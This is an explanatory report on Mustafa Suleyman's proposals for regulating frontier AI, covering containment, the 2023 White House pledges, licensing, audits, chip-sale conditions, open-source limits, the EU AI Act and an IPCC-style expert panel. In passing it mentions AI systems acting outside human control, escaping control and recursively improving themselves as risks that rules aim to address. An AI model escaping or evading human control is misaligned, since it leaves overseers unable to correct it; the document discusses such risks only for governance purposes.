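# Mustafa Suleyman on AI regulation, licensing and the EU AI Act

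## Who Suleyman is and why he wants AI regulated

Mustafa Suleyman is a British entrepreneur who co-founded the AI companies DeepMind and Inflection AI and has run Microsoft's AI division since March 2024. In 2023, while chief executive of Inflection, he called more openly than most of his peers for governments to regulate frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a few companies build with very large computing resources. He gave his reasons in an article for *Foreign Affairs*, in the book *The Coming Wave*, written with the publisher Michael Bhaskar, and in several interviews around its release that September.

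Suleyman dropped out of Oxford to help start a telephone helpline for young Muslims, and later worked on human rights policy for the Mayor of London. In 2010 he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. Google bought the company in 2014. Suleyman ran DeepMind's applied work, moved to a policy job at Google in 2019, and left in 2022 to start Inflection, which made a conversational assistant called Pi.

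Suleyman told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation with a podcast on AI risk, that Inflection had about 40 staff and was training models on 6,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and that it would have 22,000 by December 2023. He expected to train models 100 times larger than the existing frontier within 18 months. So he was asking for rules on a business he was expanding quickly. When he argued for limits on the free release of future models, he called his position "a bit of a total conflict of interest" and hoped other people would make the case too.

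### Containment

Suleyman and Bhaskar's central idea in *The Coming Wave* is containment, which they define as "the ability to monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". The word comes from American policy towards the Soviet Union. In Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, an interview from the week of the book's launch, Suleyman said he did not see technology as a Soviet-style adversary, but thought keeping control of it would take the same sort of long-range plan.

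Containment in this sense is broader than regulation. *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* (Suleyman, 2023), an excerpt from the book, describes technical, social and legal mechanisms that work together. They are more like guardrails than a sealed box, though Suleyman would still seal off rogue malware and pathogens. He also offers nine questions for judging how containable a technology is. Most of them suggest that AI is hard to contain, because it has many uses, consists of software that people can copy, is falling in price, may come to act without supervision, and offers a great deal to any state that gets ahead in it. On one question AI looks easier to contain, because advanced chips need specialised machines, materials and knowledge that few places have. Suleyman thinks this helps containment "in the near term".

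His case for state action starts from the historical claim, made in the book's opening pages, that nearly every important technology "gets cheaper and easier to use, and ultimately it proliferates". Inventors then lose control over what happens. Suleyman (2025), in *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman’s The Coming Wave*, gives the example of Thomas Edison, who meant the phonograph for recording people's thoughts and helping the blind, and was horrified when most buyers wanted music. Suleyman thought AI was following the same pattern, but faster. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). He told 80,000 Hours that three years later, developers were getting similar performance from 1.5 or 2 billion.

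In Suleyman's view, cheap AI spreads the power to get things done, so he treats it as a problem for governments and not only for consumers. Small groups, perhaps single people, could acquire what he calls "state-like powers". In Connecticut Public's *Leading voice in AI, who worries about its consequences, favors regulating it*, interviewer Steve Inskeep asked whether one person might someday have surveillance powers for which the Chinese government would now need a million staff. Suleyman said that was "unfortunately correct".

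Nobody in the AI business has much reason to stop building models. Companies stand to make enormous sums, researchers want to publish, and the American and Chinese governments each fear falling behind the other. Suleyman applied this reasoning to his own company, Inflection, saying that the models would get built anyway if it stayed out. He may well be right, but every laboratory can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, none of them will hold back. The argument is a better case for a rule that binds everyone than for any one company's training plans.

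He had also watched companies try to restrain themselves and fail. DeepMind's founders made an ethics and safety board a condition of the sale to Google. Google later appointed an outside ethics board of nine members, with no legal power to block anything. It fell apart within a week, after campaigners objected to one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her past remarks about gay and transgender people. Suleyman and his colleagues also planned to spin DeepMind out as a "global interest company" with a legal duty to consider everyone its work affected. Alphabet, Google's parent, dropped the idea after seeing what happened to the board. "Naturally, power doesn't want that," Suleyman said of outside oversight. He concluded that dealing with most of the threats in his book is the nation-state's job.

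### Why regulation is not enough

If rivalry stops companies from holding back, it should stop states too. Suleyman accepts this, and it is the main reason he calls regulation "essential" but "not enough" on its own. Governments want both to control the technology and to own the best of it. He points to China, which has strict rules for civilian AI and, according to the Western defence officials he cites, no meaningful limits on military use. He also argues that regulators write rules for dangers they can foresee, usually those of the last wave of technology, and that laws don't stop accidents or determined criminals and leave the financial rewards unchanged.

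The book therefore ends with ten steps, only some of which are regulation in the ordinary sense. *AI's Wave*, a 2024 review by Mitcham and Fuchs, goes through the list, which begins with an "Apollo program" for safety research, audits to check that safety measures work, and ways of buying time such as export controls. Suleyman wants critics to build things instead of only writing about them, and companies to tie their profits to a larger purpose. He wants governments to develop technology themselves, keep experts on staff, and reach an international agreement comparable to the nuclear treaties. The remaining steps are a more cautious culture among researchers, a popular movement for containment, and enough coherence that the other nine reinforce each other.

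Mitcham and Fuchs find much of this naive. Putting a man on the moon was daunting, they argue, but making AI safe across the world is more like lifting people out of poverty, a "wicked problem" that money alone would not solve. They are less critical of the proposals for government involvement and treaties, but ask whether any nation or international body could detect and prevent dangerous development elsewhere. This is their strongest objection, because Suleyman's own account of proliferation implies that one gap may be enough. He does not answer it in the book, and more or less admits this when he writes, "Right now no one has such a plan."

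In interviews, Suleyman could make regulating AI sound much easier than he does in his book. Confino's Fortune article, *AI's existential threat is a 'completely bonkers distraction'*, quotes him telling *MIT Technology Review* a week earlier, "We're totally going to be able to regulate it." He expected the kinds of rules that had worked on earlier technologies to work on AI too, and gave aviation as a precedent. Yet in the book he raises the same argument, with cars, planes and medicines as the examples, and replies, "If only it were that simple." The two positions can be reconciled if ordinary safety rules work well on large companies' products, as they do on airliners, but fail to control the wider spread of the technology.

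### The "bonkers distraction" remark

In the *MIT Technology Review* interview, Suleyman said "the existential-risk stuff has been a completely bonkers distraction," referring to talk of AI destroying humanity or permanently ruining its prospects. He said there were "like 101 more practical issues" to discuss, and named privacy, bias, facial recognition and online moderation.

This seems at odds with the opening pages of Suleyman's book, which appear in Porchlight Books' *The Coming Wave* (2024). He warns there that AI and synthetic biology could let bad actors cause catastrophe "on an unimaginable scale". He adds that if containment proves impossible, the consequences for the human species are "dramatic, potentially dire".

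The 80,000 Hours interview, which came out the same week as the book, partly explains it. In it he distinguished misuse, where people do harm with AI, from autonomy, where AI acts outside human control. He thought misuse was a present concern and autonomy was about a decade off, though he stressed that by "10 years" he just meant the medium term. He still gave "a nontrivial percentage to some kind of existential threat over a decade". His complaint was that talk of superintelligence and paperclips (a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips consumes everything else) led officials to decide the subject was not for them, whereas national security people listened when he talked about misuse. When the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pressed him on whether AI systems might come to pursue their own goals, he replied "I didn't mean to trivialise it" and said the problem needed ten times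 as many people.

Suleyman had made this more careful version of the point in public before the blunter "bonkers" remark came out. In the later interview, he also proposed limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI that may then improve its successors, and suggested that it might need a licence, as work with anthrax does. People who worry about existential risk have long been concerned about recursive self-improvement.

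So the remark fits the book if he was rejecting a timescale and a style of argument. His list of practical issues is harder to reconcile with the book, where he writes that without containment every discussion of a technology's ethical shortcomings is "inconsequential". Speaking to *MIT Technology Review*, he put bias and privacy ahead of the catastrophic questions, which is the opposite of the book's ranking, though he may have been talking about what people would listen to in 2023.

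### The White House commitments

Suleyman's first formal commitment to a government on AI safety while at Inflection came before the book. On 21 July 2023 President Joe Biden received seven companies at the White House. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These commitments were safety pledges without legal force.

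The companies made eight pledges. They promised to have insiders and outside experts attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, including help with biological weapons and hacking, and to share what they learned about risks with each other and with governments. They also promised to guard unreleased model weights (the files that contain a trained model) against theft and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. The other four pledges were to make AI-generated sound and images identifiable, publish reports on what models could and could not do, study harms to society such as bias, and use AI on large problems such as cancer and climate change.

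The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the full text of the pledges, limited those that mentioned particular models to models more powerful overall than any then released, so they did not cover GPT-4 or its contemporaries. The companies faced no penalty for breaking a promise. O'Brien and Miller (2023), in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, pointed out that the pledges called for outside oversight without settling who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

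In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no tests and applied them to the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. They based the scores on what each company had published by the end of that year. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, Microsoft scored 73.3%, and Inflection scored 36.7%, the lowest of the original seven. Inflection scored zero for protecting model weights, but it was one of two companies to get credit for empowering its trust and safety team.

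These scores measure disclosure, so a company that kept a promise without publicizing it would fail. Suleyman had also left Inflection nine months before the cut-off, which makes the figure a poor measure of his own good faith. It is better evidence of how the pledges were designed. Wang and colleagues found that nobody had created a mechanism to monitor the pledges or report progress to the public, so outsiders can't tell whether a promise was kept.

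Suleyman made only modest claims for the pledges at the time. Inflection AI's *The precautionary principle* (2023), the company's statement on the day, calls them "a small but positive first step" and looks forward to comprehensive regulation, including a legal ban on AI in electioneering. In August he wrote that such pledges were welcome but "no substitute for legally binding national and international regulation". He later told 80,000 Hours that some of them should become law, and that signing had at least given Inflection a part in the discussions. The White House had also described the pledges as only a first step towards binding obligations, and Biden (2023), in *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, said that managing the risks would take "some new laws, regulations, and oversight".

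The August comment comes from the *Foreign Affairs* article *The AI power paradox*, in which the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) sketched what binding international rules might look like. They wanted governance to be precautionary, with developers having to prove their systems safe; agile enough to change as the technology does; inclusive, with AI companies helping to write the rules and signing the agreements while states keep the final veto; impermeable, because a single unregulated country or company could undo everyone else's work; and targeted, with different tools for different risks. They proposed at least three international regimes based on these principles. A scientific body like the UN's climate panel would establish the facts, an arrangement centred on the United States and China would limit the spread of dangerous systems by monitoring chips and data centres,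 and a "Geotechnology Stability Board", modelled on the body that monitors global finance, would respond to crises and could order the removal of an extremely dangerous model from the internet. They called the approach "technoprudentialism" and admitted that few powerful constituencies wanted it.

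## Licences, audits and chip sales: his 2023 proposals for the United States

Suleyman was more specific about what the United States could do on its own. In the summer and early autumn of 2023, he suggested licences, audits, conditions on chip sales, a cabinet-level technology post, a ban on AI in election campaigns and limits on open-source models. He made most of these suggestions in a sentence or two in interviews and Twitter posts, and often didn't say what would trigger a rule or who would enforce it.

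### Licensing

Suleyman wanted governments to license powerful AI systems, according to Axios. Under a licensing rule, a company needs a regulator's permission before it can train or release a powerful model. Suleyman cited aviation as the precedent, saying aircraft are "unbelievably safe" because of "an extremely strict licensing regime". He also thought the reasoning behind US export controls on China could apply within the United States, to limit who develops the most powerful AI.

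On Twitter he was blunter: "Powerful AI systems are inevitable. Strict licensing and regulation is also inevitable." In August 2023, Zach Stein-Perlman copied the post into a forum thread begun by Leong (2023), *What do we know about Mustafa Suleyman's position on AI Safety?* Suleyman's words are literally a prediction, but he seems to have welcomed what he predicted, since he added that the key thing was to get the safest and most widely beneficial versions of both. In *Foreign Affairs*, Suleyman and Bremmer listed licensing among the tools that AI would need within a few years, along with safety tests, product registration and checks on who the customers are.

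He came closest to setting a threshold when he told Axios that the industry would be "welcoming government in" once models were 100 times larger than the 2023 frontier. He saw no "real harm at this stage", he said, but would rather act too early than too late. He didn't name an agency to issue the licences or describe what a company would have to show to get one. It is also unclear whether he meant to license training, release or both.

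Suleyman had himself pointed out one problem with the aviation comparison three weeks before the Axios interview. He and Bremmer wrote that AI systems are "not like cars or airplanes", whose hardware improves in small steps and whose worst failures are individual accidents. He used the comparison again in late September, when he told the Council on Foreign Relations that some aircraft parts have a failure rate of one in ten million. Few people understand those parts in detail, he argued, but regulators and reliable behaviour reassure everyone else, and AI could meet the same standard. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University who was on the panel, disagreed. She said engineers have spent decades developing ways to check that an autopilot will do what they expect, and those methods don't work on deep learning systems, the kind behind chatbots.

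Toner's objection is serious for any licensing scheme, because a regulator who can't test for safety has little basis for granting or refusing a licence. Suleyman responded at the same event by proposing to put the burden of proof on developers and perhaps to demand "provable safety". He called this idea "lightly held" and did not explain how anyone would prove safety.

He also floated a narrower licence for recursive self-improvement, the work he had likened to handling anthrax. "Maybe that should even be a licensed activity," he told *MIT Technology Review*, in a passage that Confino quotes. The licence would depend on the kind of work a developer does, whatever the size of the model. He wanted governments to have "direct access" to developers so that they could check, but he had not worked out a licensing scheme.

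His reason for worrying about self-improvement also shows how hard the licence would be to enforce. In Marketplace's *It's imperative* (2023), he estimated that only 20 organisations could then train really powerful models, but that 200 million people might be able to within a decade, and that one of them would take the risk. A regulator can inspect 20 organisations but not 200 million people, and Suleyman conceded in the same interview that nuclear controls have worked because the materials are expensive, dangerous and hard to handle, "quite unlike" AI software. A law would also need to define what it covers. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that existing law had no framework for self-improvement or autonomy in software, and that diplomats at the UN had spent almost twenty years trying to define autonomy for weapons alone.

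### Audits and outside testing

When 80,000 Hours asked which commitments should become mandatory for all major AI labs in the US and UK, Suleyman put "scale audits" first, explaining them with the question "What size is your latest model?" He put a framework for harmful capabilities second, saying that models should not make it easier for people without specialist knowledge to build bombs or biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. He had already called on Twitter for "Scale & Capabilities Audits" of the largest training runs.

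Scale is the easy part to audit because developers know how much computing they use. Suleyman said that Inflection disclosed its own total and that Google DeepMind should do the same for its Gemini model. He did not specify the scale at which the audit requirement would begin or what should happen after an auditor recorded the figure.

Size has also become a weaker guide to what a model can do. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that nearly every major AI regulation, in force or in draft, assumes that new capabilities come mainly from bigger training runs, and that recent events have undermined this assumption. Suleyman had noticed part of the problem, and often pointed out that small models were catching up with GPT-3. An audit that measured only size would miss a small but dangerous model, so the capability tests in his proposal have held up better than the half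 based on size.

For the testing, Suleyman preferred to use penetration testers, the consultants whom companies hire to break into their own systems. He had discussed the idea with Jen Easterly, then head of the US cybersecurity agency. Many penetration testers already have security clearance, and their business depends on keeping secrets, yet they can state publicly whether a client meets a standard. He thought academics, the obvious choice, were less practical because a doctoral student who had seen inside one lab might soon take a job at a competitor. He also did not think visits like those of the philosopher Toby Ord, who came to DeepMind almost every week for years, were a practical form of oversight.

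This is a sensible answer to the leaking problem, but it is weaker on independence. A consultant who wants repeat business has a reason to go easy on the client, and Suleyman did not say who would choose or pay the testers. In *Foreign Affairs*, he and Bremmer had wanted stronger oversight, in which regulators could examine the core technology directly as well as track it from a distance.

Suleyman left the sharing of security flaws off his list of legal duties. He hoped companies would tell each other about flaws in confidence, about 60 days before the public found out, but thought a legal requirement would be "a bit complicated".

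### Chips as a lever

Suleyman's most unusual proposal was to use chip sales to spread American rules abroad. Nearly every developer of large models needed processors from Nvidia, a US company, and he told the *Financial Times* that this made them "an incredibly practical chokepoint". *U.S. should use Nvidia's powerful chips as a 'chokepoint' to force adoption* (Gordon, 2023) quotes the interview, published on 1 September. Suleyman said the United States should require "any consumer of Nvidia chips" to sign up to at least the White House voluntary commitments, "and more likely, more than that". He rated the odds of Congress passing AI legislation as "very low", which may be why he turned to chip sales, an area Washington was already controlling.

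Under the proposal, a Canadian start-up that wanted 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train a chatbot would have to accept the eight White House pledges before Nvidia could ship the order. The pledges would commit it to letting outsiders attack its models, protecting its model weights and publishing reports on what the models can do. But the pledges about particular models covered only those more powerful than anything released by July 2023, so they would not apply to a modest chatbot unless the proposal's "more than that" included terms that did.

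If the start-up trained a record-breaking model and skipped the outside tests, it would already have the chips. Washington could block its next order, but only if somebody had noticed, and Suleyman named no one to check. If the start-up rented its computing from a cloud company, the cloud company would be the buyer, and the start-up might never have signed anything. Control over chip sales would also lose most of its effect if the finished model leaked because, as Suleyman and Bremmer had written two weeks earlier, a trained model needs far fewer chips to run than it took to train.

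Suleyman can't have meant "any consumer" literally. Howard (2023) points out in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that the chips used to train AI models are the same hardware that people use for computer games. Nobody was proposing that gamers make safety pledges. Suleyman presumably meant large orders of top-end chips, but he gave no cut-off.

Nvidia declined to comment. It had reason to dislike the idea, since up to a quarter of its data-centre revenue came from China and its finance chief had just warned investors about the long-term cost of export restrictions.

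The United States already restricted sales of these chips by country. It had barred sales of the most advanced ones to China in 2022, and by the time of Suleyman's interview it had extended the limits to parts of the Middle East, as Finextra's *Google DeepMind co-founder argues US should set AI global standards* notes. Suleyman's condition would instead have restricted sales according to what buyers promised. He told 80,000 Hours that the H800, a version of the chip that Chinese companies could still buy, probably slowed them by only 30% to 50%, but that being denied the next generation would hurt them much more. He called the controls "a declaration of economic war" and expected China to retaliate. Yet he also told the Council on Foreign Relations that chips were "a great lever" for getting China to negotiate on safety.

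On the same panel, Toner said that the broadest US restrictions gave companies in every country a reason to build supply chains without American technology. Suleyman's proposal would have provoked less of this because a pledge is much easier to accept than a ban, but Toner's warning would apply more as Washington added to the pledge. Export controls meant to keep Nvidia's best chips from China were still in place in July 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that when the Chinese company Moonshot released a model almost equal to the best American ones that month, some observers suspected it had obtained the chips anyway.

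### A cabinet-level post and a ban on AI in elections

The idea that Suleyman wanted a cabinet-level AI regulator goes back to a Politico podcast interview, *This tech exec has a plan to rein in AI* (2023), released on 6 September. The programme notes mention only his ten steps for governments and companies. In *What are we unleashing?*, an interview for the business newsletter DealBook, Mattu (2023) calls the proposal "Cabinet-level tech ministers". That phrase is Mattu's summary, and Suleyman does not discuss the subject in his later answers.

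A minister sets policy and argues for it inside the government, while a regulator grants permissions and punishes those who break the rules. Other remarks by Suleyman fit the minister better. Toner told the Council on Foreign Relations that aviation and medical regulators should handle AI in their own fields, and that a single agency for every AI problem was "never going to work". Suleyman said he strongly agreed. He thought existing regulators could make a lot of progress, and that the main gaps were self-improvement and autonomy. A technology minister could coordinate that arrangement, but would still need some agency to issue the licences.

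He was much firmer about elections. "We should legally ban use of AIs and chatbots in any kind of electioneering," he wrote on Twitter, and such a ban was third on the list of legal requirements he gave 80,000 Hours. He said a chatbot should not tell users whom it would vote for, or even explain the difference between two candidates. He accepted that this would deprive voters of useful information, but preferred to "take it all off the table".

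Critics had pointed out to him that freely available models could still write campaign material. He replied that the rule did not have to stop everyone. Large providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google could forbid political use in their terms of service, which would make it a little harder and perhaps a bit taboo. This would be a much smaller step than a legal ban, since it needs no regulator and a company could drop the rule whenever it liked. He did not define electioneering, so it is unclear whether the term would cover a campaign volunteer using AI to tidy up an email. He also did not address the free-speech challenge that a US law against AI answering voters' questions would surely face.

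### Open-source models

Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-source model. On Twitter, Suleyman predicted that "naive open source - in 20 yrs time - will almost certainly cause catastrophe" if left unchecked. By "naive" he meant releasing every new generation of frontier models without asking what it could do. The post angered many people, and he told 80,000 Hours that they had misread it as an attack on existing models. He thought it was good that Meta's open model, Llama 2, was available, and did not believe it had materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

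Suleyman was talking about models 100 to 10,000 times larger, so the "20 years" is puzzling, because in the same interview he expected models 1,000 times larger within three years. By his own figures, the models that worried him could have arrived by 2026.

He was vague about what he wanted done about them. He told Axios that control would remain possible because AI runs on physical chips and cables and the internet is "quite a well-policed environment". He and Bremmer accepted that "some level of online censorship will be necessary", and hoped that the United States and China would build safety limits into open models together. But they also noted that Llama's first version had leaked within days of its debut. Speaking to 80,000 Hours, he praised a critic who had compared restricting open models to stopping rain by catching it in your hands. He agreed that it was "insanely hard", but called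 it "the conversation that we have to be having".

Suleyman also forecast, wrongly, that open models would stay two to three years behind the frontier until at least 2028. Moonshot publishes its models' weights, and its July 2026 model nearly matched the leading American systems. It may have achieved this partly by training on the outputs of American models, as many people speculated at the time. A regulator who finds a dangerous capability in a frontier model may now have months rather than years before something similar is free to download. This makes his worry more pressing and the remedy harder to carry out.

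### Who gains from a licence

Jeremy Howard, a researcher who promotes open AI development, had attacked licensing before Suleyman's book came out. He was criticising a white paper on frontier AI regulation, but his argument also applies to Suleyman's proposal. He argued that a newcomer would need permission to build anything as good as the best existing model, while companies that already had such models would keep full use of them. Everyone else would get a restricted service, such as a chatbot. He expected this gap to grow, because companies can use strong models to build stronger ones. He also thought there would be a strong incentive to gain influence over whoever controlled the licensing board. He wanted governments to regulate risky uses of AI, not model development.

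A former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses the US airwaves, made a similar case from experience in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024). The commission oversees more than three million licences. Broadcasting licences were supposed to promote competition and a diversity of voices, but the duties attached to them were weakened at the industry's urging, while the privileges remained. He also expected "pirate AI", like pirate radio, because people who couldn't get a licence would use open models. He favoured standards for every provider, enforced by a new federal agency.

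These two criticisms are hard for Suleyman to answer together. Open models let people get around licensing, so a government that wants licensing to work has to restrict them too, as he suggested for future generations of models. But restricting them would remove the main alternative to the big companies and make the concentration of power that Howard warned about more likely.

Inflection stood to gain from some of these proposals. It had raised over a billion dollars from investors including Nvidia, Microsoft and Bill Gates, and a deal with Nvidia had given it one of the world's biggest stockpiles of AI hardware, according to OODA Loop's *DeepMind's cofounder* (2023). It had also signed the pledges that Suleyman wanted to impose on chip buyers, and it disclosed its computing power. Suleyman said Inflection was not working on self-improvement or autonomy, so a licence for self-improving AI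 would have applied to its rivals.

His proposals could also have worked against Nvidia and his own company, Inflection. Inflection was due within 18 months to reach the size at which he would welcome government involvement, so a rule that applied from that size would have covered it early. Conditions on chip sales could have lost Nvidia customers.

Suleyman told 80,000 Hours he could see that he appeared to be "just reinforcing my own success", but added, "Unfortunately, I still believe I'm right." That answers doubts about his sincerity, but Howard's objection is to the effects of licences, and it holds even if everyone asking for them is sincere. Suleyman's better reply was that the spread of power to huge numbers of people is the primary threat to the stability of states, while concentrated power is "equally bad" and needs its own safeguards. He and Bremmer told governments to guard against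 regulatory capture, where an industry bends the rules to suit itself, and insisted that close supervision of the largest companies need not stifle start-ups. They did not say how a licensing body would avoid capture.

The dispute continued in July 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was by then calling for a federal agency, modelled on the aviation regulator, that could block a model's release. It adds that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had the lawyers and security teams to get through certification, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Critics feared that such rules would entrench the biggest companies. The Trump administration had repeatedly said it did not want a licensing regime, but it had intervened twice that summer to restrict or delay access to frontier models.

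## What he has said of the EU AI Act and the UK approach

Suleyman has said very little in public about the EU AI Act, a general law on AI that came into force in August 2024. The European Union had already been writing it for two years when he was making his proposals to Washington. He took a larger part in the British debate, at least in 2023, when he proposed an international panel of experts and, shortly afterwards, attended the UK government's AI Safety Summit.

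### How the Act works

The Act regulates AI mainly by what people use it for, and sorts the uses by risk. It bans the few uses in the highest risk category. According to the European Commission, which drafted the law, these include social scoring, AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities, and predicting whether someone will commit a crime based only on a profile of them.

The tier below the bans covers high-risk uses, such as helping to decide who gets a job or a loan, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. A company that sells credit-scoring software to banks, for example, must first put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. An independent body may have to assess some types of system. The company must also list the software in an EU database and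 report serious incidents. A bank that uses the software must tell loan applicants that AI is involved and assign someone to oversee the system.

Chatbots and deepfakes face lighter rules, meant to let people know that they are dealing with AI. Most other systems face no new duties.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Their developers must document how the models work, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training material. Developers have further duties if a model poses "systemic risks", which the Act presumes if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion calculations. These risks include the model helping someone carry out a biological attack or escaping human control. The developer must test for these risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission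 can extend these duties to smaller models, or exempt a larger one that is no longer among the most advanced.

By December 2026 much of the Act applied, but not the high-risk rules. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows that the original bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models in August 2025. Enforcement of both began in August 2026. A further ban, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026.

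The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates as December 2027 for those uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission had argued for more time because the European standards bodies had missed their August 2025 deadline, leaving companies without detailed standards for how to comply.

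### His comments on the Act

Suleyman's only direct comment on the Act appears to be a passage in *The Coming Wave*, published in September 2023, when the law was still a draft. He calls it one of the most "advanced, ambitious, and farsighted" attempts at regulation so far, but uses it to show why regulation is difficult. Different critics said that the draft dwelt on risks that didn't exist yet, that it didn't look far enough ahead, that big technology companies had watered it down, or that it would drive research and jobs out of Europe. He doesn't say which of them he agrees with. He takes their disagreement as a sign that any regulation of AI "will almost certainly leave gaps", though he adds that laws like the Act "at least hint at a world where containment is on the map".

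The passage describes the banned and high-risk uses but doesn't mention general-purpose models, which were Inflection's business. The draft the EU passed in June 2023 did require developers to share what data they trained on, as Confino noted that September. The book may have gone to press too early to cover that draft.

Suleyman does not appear to have commented publicly on the finished Act, its rules for the largest models or the delay. *Microsoft AI chief says regulation is not a bad thing* (Gao, 2026) reported in September 2026 that he thought people should not automatically see regulation as bad, but he was speaking about regulation in general. Microsoft has taken corporate positions on the Act, but he may not share them.

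His prediction about gaps has held up fairly well. The Act exempts AI made exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and Suleyman had argued that regulation was least able to restrain rivalry between states. The missing standards also support his view that technology moves faster than the people writing rules for it.

His claim that governments "regulate the last wave" fits the Act less well. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, argue that the Act's treatment of general-purpose models is a significant shift from reacting to technology towards anticipating it, though they say it is unresolved whether regulators can enforce the rules and keep them current. The Commission can change the computing threshold and the list of high-risk uses without a new law.

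### How his 2023 proposals compare with the Act

Suleyman wanted licences, but the EU AI Act works more like European product-safety law. A company can sell credit-scoring software without a licence if it shows that the software meets the requirements. Developers of general-purpose models don't need a licence either, even for models in the top tier.

The Act's extra duties are lighter than a licence, but they start at a much smaller scale than the models Suleyman had in mind, which were 100 times beyond the 2023 frontier. Inflection could have reached the Act's threshold in about seven weeks with its 6,000 H100 chips, assuming each chip managed 400 trillion calculations a second. The duties would therefore have applied to a company like his long before his own threshold did.

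His idea of a licence for recursive self-improvement has no real equivalent in the Act. The Commission says that research and development before a model's release fall outside the law, but a laboratory that used AI to build better AI would be doing the risky work at that stage. The Act does address part of the danger by requiring developers of the largest models to assess the risk of losing control of them.

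The Act and Suleyman's proposals both involve testing models for dangerous capabilities. The Act makes developers responsible for the tests, whereas Suleyman wanted outsiders such as penetration testers to carry them out. He was stricter than the Act on elections, as he wanted to ban AI from campaigning altogether. The Act classes certain uses of AI in democratic processes as high-risk, so the main duties for them do not apply until December 2027.

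Suleyman and the EU both favour limits on facial recognition. The Act bans collecting face images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build databases. It also bans police from using facial recognition to identify people in public in real time, unless a member state allows exceptions for purposes such as finding a missing person, preventing a terror attack or investigating one of 16 very serious crimes. Even then, police normally need advance permission from a judge or an independent authority.

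The Commission justifies the limits partly on the grounds that an error rate of 0.1% is serious when police scan large crowds. At a station with 100,000 passengers a day, that rate would mean about 100 errors daily. Suleyman agrees with the EU only in general terms, since the Fortune article reports that he wanted to limit facial recognition but does not specify which uses he would forbid.

### The proposal for an expert panel

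In October 2023, two weeks before the British summit, Suleyman and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called in the *Financial Times* for an international panel on AI safety. They modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research for governments. Their article, *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023), proposed that the panel report regularly on which models existed, what they could do, who was using them and where they might be in three years. Computer scientists and researchers would run the panel, which would collect evidence but do no research of its own.

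The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published a fuller version on 27 October, titled *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023). Its seven signatories included Ian Bremmer and Dario Amodei. They said the panel should "avoid acquiring regulatory or policymaking authority" and should protect companies' intellectual property, so that companies would be comfortable sharing detailed information. They left open how to fund the panel and how to win broad international support.

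If the panel had concluded that a company's next model could help someone make a biological weapon, it could have told governments and the public, but it could not have stopped the release, fined the company, proposed a law or forced the company to hand over its test results. Suleyman and Schmidt hoped that a trusted body would create an expectation of openness, and said the panel would rely on public information where companies refused full access.

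This is a bigger handicap for AI than for climate science. Anyone can measure atmospheric temperature without an oil company's permission, but much of the evidence about frontier models is inside the companies that build them. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, from IAPS, another think tank, adds that AI's effects are harder to measure and predict than those of climate change, and more entangled in rivalry between states.

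The panel was also the mildest part of what Suleyman and Bremmer had proposed in August. He and Schmidt warned against charging "head first into over-regulating" before lawmakers understood what AI was. Six weeks earlier, he had told Axios that governments were "moving faster than they've really ever moved" on a new technology. Perhaps he wanted to start with something governments could agree on, since the article calls the panel "above all achievable". Schmidt also helped write the article. But Suleyman's stated preference for acting too early is hard to put into practice if politicians must first wait for experts to explain what they are regulating.

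### The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park

The summit was held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Delegates from 27 governments attended, along with the heads of leading AI companies. TIME's *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (2023) reports that officials did not try to agree on enforceable rules. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that companies would give governments early access to their models for safety tests, but gave few details. He also said that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would chair a body to report on the scientific consensus about frontier AI. This body resembled part of what Suleyman and Schmidt had proposed, though it isn't clear whether their proposal had any influence.

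Suleyman told journalists at the AI safety summit that regulators should "focus on the big guys". "We have all the resources, we're building the largest models," he said, as quoted in City A.M.'s *Entrepreneur says ‘focus on the big guys’ at AI safety summit*. He called open-source AI "a real conundrum", because it helps start-ups and academics but also lets anyone have a huge impact on the world. He was pleased that delegates were discussing which capabilities governments would regulate over the next five to ten years.

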